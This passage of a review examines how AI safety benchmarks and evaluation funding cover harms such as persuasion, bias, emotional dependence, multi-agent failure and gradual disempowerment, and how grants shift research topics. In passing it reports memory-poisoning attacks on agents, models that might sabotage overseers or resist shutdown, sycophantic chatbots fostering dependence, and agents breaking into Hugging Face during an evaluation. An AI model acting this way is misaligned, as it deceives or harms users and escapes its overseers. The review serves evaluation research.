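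The small figures are inflated as well. Misalignment questions make up 96% of the loss-of-control total, and Prandi and colleagues note that most of them come from philosophy exams and test knowledge of ethical theories. More than half of the CBRN total comes from questions labelled as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, nearly all of them in Humanity's Last Exam. The classifier gave that label to 1,852 of the exam's 2,500 questions, the hallucination label also to 1,852, and the reliability label to 1,855, so it may have given most of the questions the same set of labels.

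The percentages aren't exactly shares of questions, because one question can have several labels. There are about 213,000 labels for 194,955 questions. A question labeled as both hallucination and bias, for example, counts twice in the manipulation total.

Even with the generous labels, the six benchmarks are poor tests of dangerous capabilities because they contain almost nothing on hacking, weapons or loss of control. But six general benchmarks are too small and unrepresentative a sample to show that these risks are "almost completely absent" from the evaluation landscape.

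### Why the two surveys disagree

Bias is the clearest example of how both surveys can be right. BBQ accounts for 96.4% of the bias questions that Prandi and colleagues counted. One team wrote its 58,000 questions, and any developer can use them, but none has to. Of the five developers in that review, only OpenAI and Anthropic had cited BBQ. Two-thirds of release reports still include no bias results, even though there is plenty of material for testing it.

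Both surveys also leave out a large group of tests that developers run with outside specialists. Reuel and colleagues looked at developers' joint evaluations with the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, but excluded them because subjects such as biosecurity were outside the survey's scope. Prandi and colleagues acknowledged that companies commission specialised tests from METR and Apollo, but did not count them either. Governments were already using Cybench and LAB-Bench before either survey appeared, but a reader who relied on the two surveys alone would conclude that hardly anybody tests models for help with weapons or hacking.

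The first exclusion was reasonable, since Reuel and colleagues never claimed to cover weapons. The second is harder to defend. Prandi and colleagues argue that private evaluations are no substitute for public, standard ones, and a regulator might well agree, but not every specialist test is private. Their own table of benchmarks that developers cite includes one listed as "SecureBio", used by both OpenAI and Anthropic, which isn't among the six they analysed. They also dropped coding benchmarks as having little to do with safety, although software engineering skill is relevant to both hacking and automated AI research.

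Neither survey can show whether funded evaluators have concentrated on the threats named in developers' frameworks, because both would have left out most of what those evaluators produce. Testing this would require counting specialist tests and social-impact tests together, by the same method, before and after the funding arrived.

### Mappings from 2026

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) covers far more benchmarks, 210. Its central finding is that 81% test only for already defined risks, such as toxic language or known ways of tricking a model into misbehaving. This doesn't show whether evaluators test only the threats developers name, because some well-known risks, including toxic language, are missing from most developers' frameworks. The finding does suggest that evaluators of every kind would miss a harm nobody had thought of, whoever drew up their list of risks.

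The same review found that 79% of benchmarks reduce safety to pass or fail and ignore how severe each failure is. Such a benchmark would give the same score to a model that gives one rude answer in a hundred and a model that gives one usable nerve agent recipe in a hundred. Counting benchmarks has a similar weakness, because a test for rudeness counts as much as a test for nerve agents.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) sorts 40 benchmarks by the risk they mainly test. Most categories now have at least one benchmark, and the category for attacks on an agent's memory has seven. In a typical memory attack, someone plants a false note in the files an agent consults, and the agent acts on it weeks later.

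None of the benchmarks covers a more ordinary memory failure that involves no attacker. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its own history to save space, and the summary might drop an instruction such as "never email customers without approval". The agent would then carry on without the rule. A survey with a row for "memory" would still show the whole subject as covered.

The evidence pipeline that Emmerson and colleagues published in September 2026 is the most direct successor to Bench-2-CoP, since it also uses the EU's four risks. It draws on the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large database of AI risks that researchers have described. The team linked each benchmark to particular harms, and each harm to one of the four risks. Linking benchmarks to harms first makes it harder for a wrong answer on a chemistry exam to count as manipulation.

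The public dashboard is uneven, with 11 entries under manipulation, five under cyber offence, three under CBRN and one under loss of control. The loss-of-control entry consists of forced-choice questions about whether the model wants power, resources or survival, and a model could answer these perfectly and still sabotage its overseers.

Manipulation is again less well covered than it appears. Several of its entries test political leanings, for example by asking a model to rate democratic and autocratic leaders or to agree with authoritarian statements. Only a few come close to testing manipulation itself. In one, the model is told to persuade someone for an unethical purpose and fails if it agrees. Another tests for flattery and attempts to keep users talking.

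The dashboard and the frameworks also cover different things under the same headings. One of the dashboard's cyber entries asks models to commit fraud and cybercrime without giving them any tools, so it measures only whether they agree to help, while OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend on whether a model could succeed. The one CBRN entry that measures hazardous knowledge doesn't count towards the grade. A developer deciding whether its model had crossed a threshold would learn very little from most of these tests, even though they fit the legal category.

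The team selected the benchmarks that it thought gave the clearest evidence for each risk, using only part of its wider mapping, and says that coverage is uneven. The dashboard therefore shouldn't be treated as a coverage survey, and its single entry for loss of control doesn't show how many such tests exist.

### Questions, papers, organisations and money

These surveys differ on what is neglected partly because they count different units. Suppose one team spends $1 million on an uplift study of laboratory work, which yields one paper and no benchmark questions. Another team spends $100,000 on a program that generates 50,000 questions about stereotypes. Twenty university groups then each spend $10,000 to run those questions on different models, and each publishes a paper.

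| Unit | Help with biological weapons | Stereotypes | Which looks neglected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0 | 50,000 | Biological weapons |
| Papers | 1 | 21 | Biological weapons |
| Organisations | 1 | 21 | Biological weapons |
| Money | $1 million | $300,000 | Stereotypes |

Every figure in the table is correct, but each measures something different. Funding reflects how much effort people have made, but laboratory work is expensive, and a harm that is cheap to test may need less money. The number of organisations matters if we care about independence. The number of papers gives some indication of academic interest, though twenty papers that run the same questions will miss the same problems. For example, BBQ's questions cover nine protected characteristics, so repeating them will not reveal bias involving any other characteristic.

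Of the four units, questions are the worst for judging neglect. Adding the 322 questions in SecureBio's virology test to the Bench-2-CoP collection would raise the number directly about CBRN from 17 to 339 and give a biosecurity team a serious test, but the share of questions about CBRN would still be under 0.2%.

The funding rounds described earlier show the same problem on a smaller scale. Of the 31 projects in the AI Safety Fund's second round and the British systemic grants, four (13%) were about biology. If every project in each scheme received the same amount and the British ones received the maximum, biology's share of the money was about 18%. Counting only the ten clear evaluations raises its share of projects to 30%. Critics and defenders of these funders could therefore each cite an accurate figure that supports their view.

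A more useful measure would be whether any existing test for each harm could change a decision. MMLU's few questions on hacking could not, even if someone wrote many more of the same kind. A well-made virology test might, and so might a single reliable figure for labellers' pay, if a customer cared about it. Applying this measure would require judgement about every test, which is presumably why surveys rely on counts instead.

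Counts of public work also miss private work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. When developers grant deeper access, they usually do so under individual contracts that outsiders rarely see, and they can influence the work's scope and whether it is published. Some tests also stay private because their contents would be dangerous to publish, such as Nemesys Insights' prompts on bacterial threats. Both kinds of secrecy are probably more common in work on weapons and hacking than in work on stereotypes. Counts of public work are therefore likely to understate work on the threats in developers' frameworks more than work on other harms.

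## Five harms that gained, lost or never had evaluators

OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of threats in 2025, and Google DeepMind added it to its own a few months later. In the same year, a British government institute announced that it would not focus on bias, and lawsuits drew new attention to people's emotional dependence on chatbots. Researchers also described failures among many interacting agents and a gradual loss of human influence, two dangers that a test of a single model can easily miss. Evaluation work on these five harms mostly did not rise and fall with the developers' lists, as we would expect it to if funders simply took their threats from developers.

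### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI worried early on that language models could hold any number of convincing one-to-one conversations at almost no cost, when each one normally takes a skilled person a lot of effort. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) therefore tracked persuasion alongside cyber-attack, CBRN weapons and autonomy. A model at the medium level was about as persuasive as a typical opinion piece or a typical person in conversation. At the high level it matched a "country-wide change agent", and at the critical level it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI promised not to release a model that still scored high after safeguards, so a persuasion test could in principle have blocked a release.

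OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, saying its harms were not severe enough. By then it had also narrowed its definition of severe harm. The 2023 definition covered "the severe harm or death of many individuals", while the 2025 definition sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Both also cover hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An election swung by chatbots would be hard to fit under either definition, but "many individuals" left more room for argument. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the removal.

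OpenAI dropped the danger to public opinion from its framework but kept parts of the old category. In 2023 that category included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets or access). OpenAI now watches for deception as a way of undermining safeguards, and for social engineering as part of long-range autonomy.

In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The company had also built new evaluations with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). In the method Google DeepMind (2026) described the following March, researchers record each participant's views and then randomly assign participants to three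 groups. One group interacts with a model explicitly instructed to steer them, another with a model given no such instructions, and the third has no contact with AI. The researchers then measure views and behaviour again. They want to know how well a model manipulates people and how often it tries to.

Google still calls its manipulation threshold exploratory. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, adds a lower tier of warning for CBRN weapons and for automated research and misalignment, but not for manipulation. The manipulation threshold also covers only misuse, so it would not apply to a chatbot that makes a lonely user dependent on it without anyone directing it to.

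The UK AI Security Institute paid for a study that compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. They first published the results in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a human or an AI, without being told which, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

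The human opponents were strong. Some had come through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and all 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy positions themselves and were paid for about eight hours of research. The best persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with the control group.

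| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

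Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from how much information it can deliver. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was making false claims.

In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised the average donation by just under 7 pence, and the AI raised it by 21 pence.

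These effects faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

On OpenAI's old scale, a model that beats elite debaters clearly ranks above a typical person, but it is much harder to say whether it matches a "country-wide change agent". The study recruited paid volunteers who agreed to chat with a stranger, typically for about 14 minutes, and a campaign would struggle to get most voters to do that. Two points could decide a close election, but only if the AI reached enough voters. The study shows that researchers can measure persuasion quite precisely, but it doesn't refute OpenAI's argument, which was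 about the severity of the harm.

The experiments began in October 2025, six months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, which would have been an odd time for the institute to spend so much on the subject if it had been following OpenAI's list. It could have been following Google DeepMind, which had added manipulation a few weeks earlier. A simpler explanation is that the researchers were continuing their own work, since Hackenburg had led an earlier study of political persuasion that appeared in *Science* in 2025.

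### Bias

A model that learns from past decisions can learn to repeat the unfair ones. If it screens job applicants or helps dispatch ambulances, it may treat some groups worse across thousands of small decisions, few of which would look like a catastrophe. Many tests for bias exist, but developers now report their results in less detail. The British government also once planned for its own evaluator to cover bias. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the AI Safety Institute with a remit that ran from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

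On 14 February 2025 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

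Kyle (2025) explained the decision ten days later in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months, and that the public expected an organisation like the institute to deal with such risks. He added that other parts of his department were already handling bias, and named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports solutions to bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that businesses adopt AI safely.

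The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security "from the start", and Kyle said its work "won't change". Both claims are hard to reconcile with the remit Sunak gave it. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, pointed out that the institute had also explicitly addressed how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce biases in transport and emergency services, and had invited grant applications on those subjects. Hogarth may have been describing most of the staff's work, but the institute's remit had always included more than security.

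Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research organisation, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. He said it was unclear whether anyone else had a plan to address the harms the AI Security Institute was dropping. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics in AI development.

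Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, welcomed signs that the renamed institute might investigate the use of AI in defence, but warned that superficial checks could make unsafe systems look ready for military use. She wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry. On the day of the renaming, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Anthropic had asked for the change in remit.

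Some of the early criticism went too far. Meyer wrote that the institute was no longer watching societal risks and no longer seemed to focus on AI running out of control. But Kyle warned in his letter that models themselves could become a source of danger, and the institute later ran a large programme of alignment research and funded the persuasion study. The critics were right about bias. Universities could still test released models for it, but a government body that examines models before release had stopped looking at it, and Kyle named no other body in his letter that would take over.

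The United States made a similar change in June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The center would also look for security flaws and hidden malicious behaviour in AI from rival countries. A month later, the White House's AI Action Plan asked it to test for one kind of political slant, by studying whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions. The British government had ruled out a focus on bias of any kind.

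Both governments' priorities ended up closer to those in developers' frameworks, which would count as convergence in a comparison of the lists, but the governments gave national security as their reason. Meyer saw the British change as part of an effort to align with President Trump, since Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris. The timing fits that interpretation, though the British government never gave this reason. Either explanation could be true without developers' frameworks having influenced the decisions.

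### Emotional dependence and mental health

This harm can occur without anyone intending it. A lonely person starts confiding in a chatbot that is always available and rarely disagrees. Friends begin to seem tiring by comparison, so the person sees less of them and relies on the chatbot more. If the person also develops a delusion, a chatbot that agrees can strengthen it. Each reply might look kind to an evaluator who read it in isolation.

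The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes emotional dependence as intense need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, and habits of thought such as self-deception. It cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. If a chatbot has 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people. OpenAI looked for these signs in conversations, and they are not a diagnosis. They also don't show whether the chatbot made these people lonely or whether lonely people sought it out.

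OpenAI published those figures in October 2025 and promised to add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. In November, two legal groups announced seven lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT manipulated users emotionally, worsened their delusions and acted as a "suicide coach". In December, OpenAI offered up to $2 million in grants for research on AI and mental health. Within three months, a harm with no threshold in OpenAI's framework had gained a place in the company's routine testing and a source of money for outside researchers.

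Several new tests followed in 2026. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), an AI plays a user who becomes steadily more distressed. In one of the three themes, the simulated user believes it is in a real relationship with the chatbot. The user might mention ignoring a friend's call because it would rather stay in the chat. A good reply would be warm and still encourage the user to call back.

*EMPATH* (2026) scores emotional-support chatbots from 1 to 10 on 19 measures, including whether they foster unhealthy dependence. *CompanionBench* (2026) tests AI companions and treats over-promising and fostering dependence as a "red line", so a single instance severely lowers a chatbot's total score. *DelusionEval* (2026) measures chatbot behaviours linked to delusions.

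These tests have different standards for good chatbot behaviour. EMPATH rewards a chatbot for using evidence-based therapeutic techniques, but CompanionBench penalises one that starts a systematic course of them on its own initiative. A support service and a companion may need different rules, but a developer could raise its score on one test with a change that lowers its score on the other.

Simulated users also solve only part of the problem of slow harms. An evaluator can use them to check in an afternoon whether a model encourages a dependent user to withdraw from friends. But it would take a long study of real users to find out whether people do withdraw, or whether a model that passes the test leaves them any better off after six months.

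The lawsuits probably increased interest in these tests, but they didn't create it. DelusionEval and *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) both cite the seven suits, so the researchers knew about them, but they may have chosen the topic anyway. Before the suits, researchers had studied people's emotional dependence on the companion chatbot Replika, Anthropic had listed dependence and attachment in its 2024 call for evaluations, and OpenAI was studying its models' effects on emotional well-being by April 2025.

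Developers have also helped test for this harm indirectly. EMPATH takes at least three of its measures wholly or partly from Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released for anyone to use. One is sycophancy, or harmful deference to the user. A developer's shared tool can therefore support work on a harm that no framework names, even when the developer did not fund that work.

### Failures among many interacting agents

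A group of AI agents can fail even if every agent in it has passed its own tests. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides these failures into three kinds. Agents that share a goal may fail to coordinate, as when two self-driving cars each wait for the other to move. Agents with different goals may conflict. Agents that ought to compete may collude, for example by keeping prices high.

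The researchers also list seven conditions that make such failures more likely, including private information, feedback between agents that adapt to each other, and networks in which a small error spreads. Suppose each agent in a chain of 50 makes a serious mistake once in every 100 tasks, and no agent catches another's mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, about 40% of the chain's tasks will contain at least one. If all 50 agents are copies of the same model, their mistakes may not be independent, because they may all fail on the same unusual input. Having one copy check another's work would then be little help.

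Perfectly obedient agents can still fight if their owners want incompatible things, so making each agent obey its owner doesn't remove the danger. Hammond and colleagues complained that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. They proposed testing how well models cooperate, whether groups acquire dangerous abilities that no member has, and what happens in open-ended simulations. They also wanted researchers to check whether the simulations match real deployments.

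Tests of groups of agents are awkward for any one company to run. Ten models can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and each combination can be tested on different tasks and with different numbers of copies. A developer also can't test its agent against a rival's unreleased one. And if a group fails, it may be unclear which company's framework should have covered the problem. These difficulties could explain why the Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks have no separate threshold for groups of agents, even if both companies take the danger seriously.

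The paper by Hammond and colleagues described a known problem. It drew on earlier research into pricing algorithms that learn to collude and into sudden crashes in automated financial markets. The British government had invited work on interacting agents in 2024, and the AI Safety Fund opened its call on agents that December, two months before the paper came out. Both later funded projects on groups of agents.

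The multi-agent call of June 2026 offered the largest sum, up to $10 million. The Cooperative AI Foundation, one of the call's funders, had already published the paper, so it helped define the threat before it helped pay for research on it. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents worked together to break into Hugging Face during an evaluation. That incident may well attract more money to the subject, but it can't explain the call because it happened afterward.

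The paper's 44 authors included several researchers at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic, so people at both companies had described this threat in detail even though neither company's framework had a threshold for it.

### Gradual loss of human influence and concentration of power

Most descriptions of an AI catastrophe have it happen at a particular moment. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls these risks "decisive" and contrasts them with "accumulative" ones in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms, usually called ethical or social risks, build up and weaken society until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

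In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a process that may need no shock. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. People have some control through voting and consumer choice, and also because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, for example, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP.

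If AI does most of the work, that dependence weakens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens who pay little tax. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions may lose to faster competitors that don't. All of this could happen even if AI systems obey people and don't seek power. Kulveit and colleagues think people might become richer for a while as they lose control of the economy's direction. In the worst case, people could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses would outbid them.

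The obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. For example, if a government taxed AI profits and gave everyone an income, people would depend on it for their living. It would no longer need revenue from them, so they would have less power to make it behave well.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both accounts, objects that such scenarios assume AI will keep improving without interruption. If progress stalls while people are still better than AI at many jobs, employers and governments will go on needing them. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues also assumes that voters and politicians will fail to stop the process over many years, even though they could see it happening. They think pressures in the economy, culture and politics would reinforce one another and make resistance hard, but this is a prediction about institutions, and nobody has yet been able to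 observe it.

Testing a model before release can't settle whether it will contribute to a gradual loss of human control. Suppose a developer tests an accounting model and finds it accurate, honest and obedient. Firms in one country use it to help their accountants, while firms in another replace their accountants with it and then let it control their budgets. The test result is the same in both countries. Withholding the model might also change very little, because the firms could buy a similar one from a competitor. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with many agents and no single defining event, and concludes that much of its management would have to happen as society adopts AI.

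Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest measuring society as well as models. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI spends without supervision. For culture, they would track how much popular content comes from AI, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI are. For politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security services.

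Some of these indicators would be hard to interpret. Laws can become more complicated for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. A manager who approves every recommendation an AI makes would count as a human decision-maker, even though the AI is in effect deciding. No one knows what level of any indicator should cause alarm. Kulveit and colleagues list finding tipping points and distinguishing helpful assistance from harmful displacement as open research questions.

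Model tests could still contribute. The same researchers want evaluations of how well AI can influence people emotionally, write persuasive prose and create new ideologies, which overlaps with the work on manipulation. But most of their indicators would require surveys, company records and government statistics. A statistics office might be better placed to collect this data than an organisation that tests models. The work would also need steady funding for decades, while the calls for evaluations have mostly offered grants for single projects.

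Concentration of power is a related danger in which a small group gains control, rather than people in general losing it. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways that persuasive AI could contribute. Rich companies, campaigns or governments might get the best systems and use them to sway everyone else. Or everyone might have equal access, and the companies that supply the systems would gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. An evaluator could test for the second by asking a model to argue both sides of a hundred political questions and comparing the results. The first depends on who can afford the best systems, which no similar test of the model would reveal.

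The main calls for evaluations between 2023 and 2026 did not cover either danger as a whole. Open Philanthropy and the British government asked about jobs, which are one part of the argument. The multi-agent call explicitly excluded inequality in who can deploy powerful agents.

### What moved each case

| Harm | What changed its standing | Who offered money for tests or research | Threshold at Anthropic or OpenAI |
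|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Decisions by OpenAI and Google DeepMind; a large study | British government; Google DeepMind | OpenAI only, until April 2025 |
| Bias | A political decision | British government, until 2025 | Never |
| Emotional dependence | Usage data and lawsuits | OpenAI | Never |
| Interacting agents | Research papers, then a funding call | Google DeepMind, foundations, British government, AI Safety Fund | Never |
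| Gradual loss of influence | Research papers | No major call for evaluations | Never |

Persuasion is the only one of these harms that OpenAI or Anthropic ever gave its own threshold, and the British government paid to test it even after it lost that threshold. Emotional dependence and interacting agents attracted money without one, so a harm does not need its own threshold in these frameworks to get funding. Developers still played a large part in all three cases, since OpenAI offered the mental-health grants and Google DeepMind paid for work on both manipulation and interacting agents.

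Describing a threat in a paper was not enough by itself to attract evaluators. Kulveit and colleagues published their paper on gradual loss of influence a month before Hammond and colleagues published theirs on interacting agents, and Kulveit worked on both. Interacting agents later attracted a $10 million funding call, perhaps because a foundation already existed to promote the subject and researchers can simulate a marketplace in a laboratory. Gradual loss of influence had no comparable backer and no obvious experiment.

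Evidence of damage also seems to help a harm gain evaluators. The lawsuits over chatbots had named plaintiffs, and OpenAI could count warning signs in its own data. Bias had documented victims too, including in government scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, but ministers still dropped it. Such evidence may matter less when a government funder has chosen other priorities.

These five cases show that a harm can gain or lose evaluators without any change in developers' frameworks. They are too few to show how often this happens or how often funders follow developers. They were also chosen because something notable happened to them or because they are very hard to test, so a harm that quietly gained a grant because it appeared in a developer's framework would not have been included.

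## Whether funding changes what researchers study

The best evidence on whether funding changes what researchers study comes from medicine, engineering and energy, where economists have compared what scientists published before and after calls for proposals on specific topics. It suggests that these calls lead researchers to change topics, but usually to ones close to their earlier work, and often only temporarily.

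### What it costs to move a scientist

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, mostly lets scientists propose their own projects. It also issues requests for applications on narrow subjects, such as childhood brain tumours, and sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for each. Myers (2020) used these requests in *The Elasticity of Science* to estimate how much money scientists want to change the direction of their research.

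Myers estimated how much more money it takes to attract scientists whose earlier work is further from the topic a funder requests. Suppose a funder requests research on brain tumours in children, and two scientists see the request, one who studies these tumours in children and one who studies them in adults. If only the first applies, the grant was probably too small to make switching worthwhile for the second. If a larger grant later attracts someone whose work is just as distant from the topic, the difference between the two amounts is a rough estimate of the extra money needed. Myers made this comparison across many scientists and requests at once. He measured distance by comparing the text of each request with the scientist's earlier papers, and allowed for the number of competitors each scientist could expect.

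Persuading a scientist to change topic by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in funding, or an extra $1 million a year according to the working-paper abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). One standard deviation is a small move. In an example from the appendix to Myers's *The Elasticity of Science*, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, and the possible next projects are all still in virology. They range from a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, which is one standard deviation closer than average, through a vaccine for a monkey relative of HIV, to a method for tracking genetic changes in viruses, which is one standard deviation further away than average.

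Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimated that it would cost about $4 million to change a scientist's work by 30%, which is more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) explains that similarity to scientists' earlier work affected who applied far more than money did. Most people who answer a targeted call therefore already work on similar topics.

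Winning a grant still made some difference. Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but who had different chances of funding because of NIH budget limits unrelated to their proposals. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic NIH had requested. Both effects faded after four to five years.

These amounts may overstate the cost of changing topic in other fields. In biomedicine, changing topic can mean refitting a laboratory, and a single piece of equipment often costs more than $100,000. NIH staff also told Myers that they use requests to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants. Scientists may have avoided those subjects because they found them unpromising, in which case part of the $4 million compensates them for doing work they dislike, rather than for switching.

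### Applying may matter more than winning

The Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research gave the economists Mancuso and Broström the names of everyone who applied to 21 of its calls between 2011 and 2018. It funded 152 of the 1,234 applications. In *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (2023), Mancuso and Broström measured how closely each applicant's papers from the five years before and after the call resembled its text. They then matched the applicants with similar Swedish scientists who had not applied.

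Applicants' research moved closer to the call's topic than non-applicants' research did, by 0.12 standard deviations. But rejected applicants moved almost exactly as far as winners, and the small difference between them could easily have been chance. Mancuso and Broström suggest that writing a proposal can itself change a scientist's plans, because applicants may read up on the subject, find collaborators, and then pursue a cheaper version of the project if the foundation rejects the proposal.

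Alternatively, the applicants may have already been planning to change topics, and applied because the call suited those plans. Matching scientists on their past work can't rule this out, and Mancuso and Broström (2026) say in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* that they have not definitively separated the two explanations.

If applying for funding changes what researchers study, a study of only the AI Safety Fund's grantees would miss most of the effect. If the Swedish pattern held, the fund's second-round calls would have changed the research of some 90 rejected teams about as much as that of the 11 winners, but no award list includes the rejected teams. Comparing winners with losers would also show no effect, even if the call had changed what both groups studied.

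Other recent studies disagree about how much targeted funding changes what researchers study. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, studied 10,475 British grant recipients. Those with grants on themes chosen by the funder changed topics more than comparable scientists who had proposed their own, but both groups tended to return to their earlier topics when the grants ended. *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, a Research on Research Institute study of Norway and Switzerland, found no clear evidence that targeted grants shift topics more than open ones. Papers that credited a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, but the same researchers' wider output changed much less; a scientist can carry out the funder's project alongside their usual work.

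The strongest recent evidence that funding changes what researchers study comes from American energy research. Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026) found in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* that funded scientists moved closer to the topic of their grant than matched scientists did. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an agency that explicitly tries to bring newcomers into clean energy, and smaller for general calls from the National Science Foundation. So the design of a call seems to matter, and a funder that wants researchers to change topics probably has to recruit outsiders deliberately.

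*Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compares European and American health programmes and concludes that the programmes changed project descriptions more than the resulting publications. Applicants know which words a funder wants to read, so a tally of AI evaluation projects by title may overstate how much the work has changed.

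### How much freedom a grant leaves

Funders can also influence research through the terms of a grant. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American nonprofit, appoints biologists for about five years at a time, lets them change projects freely and tolerates early failure. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically last three to five years and pay for a specific project with results agreed in advance. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes who still depended on grants, mostly from the NIH. They gave more weight to the prize winners whose records most resembled the appointees'.

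The institute's scientists published 39% more papers than the prize winners, and 97% more papers that ranked among the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had published before. After their appointment, their papers' keywords overlapped with those of their earlier papers about 10% less than the prize winners' did. We would expect these results if long, forgiving grants let people explore.

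The institute didn't choose its scientists at random, though, and its judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. Its scientists also had generous budgets and published no more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. The comparison is good evidence that the program as a whole helped, but it can't separate the effect of freedom from the effects of money and talent.

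AI evaluation grants look more like the NIH's. The funders of the British systemic grants and the American AI Forge programme expect results within about a year. An evaluator who has promised a benchmark in that time has little chance to discover that the benchmark measures the wrong thing, let alone that a different harm deserves attention.

Scientists can still pursue work that their funders advise against. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects, and the reviewers advised him to drop the third. As Azoulay and colleagues recount, he took the money and spent almost all his effort on the third project, which eventually won him a share of a Nobel prize. An AI evaluator who needs the funder's cooperation to test an unreleased model would find it harder to ignore such advice.

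### What carries over to AI evaluation

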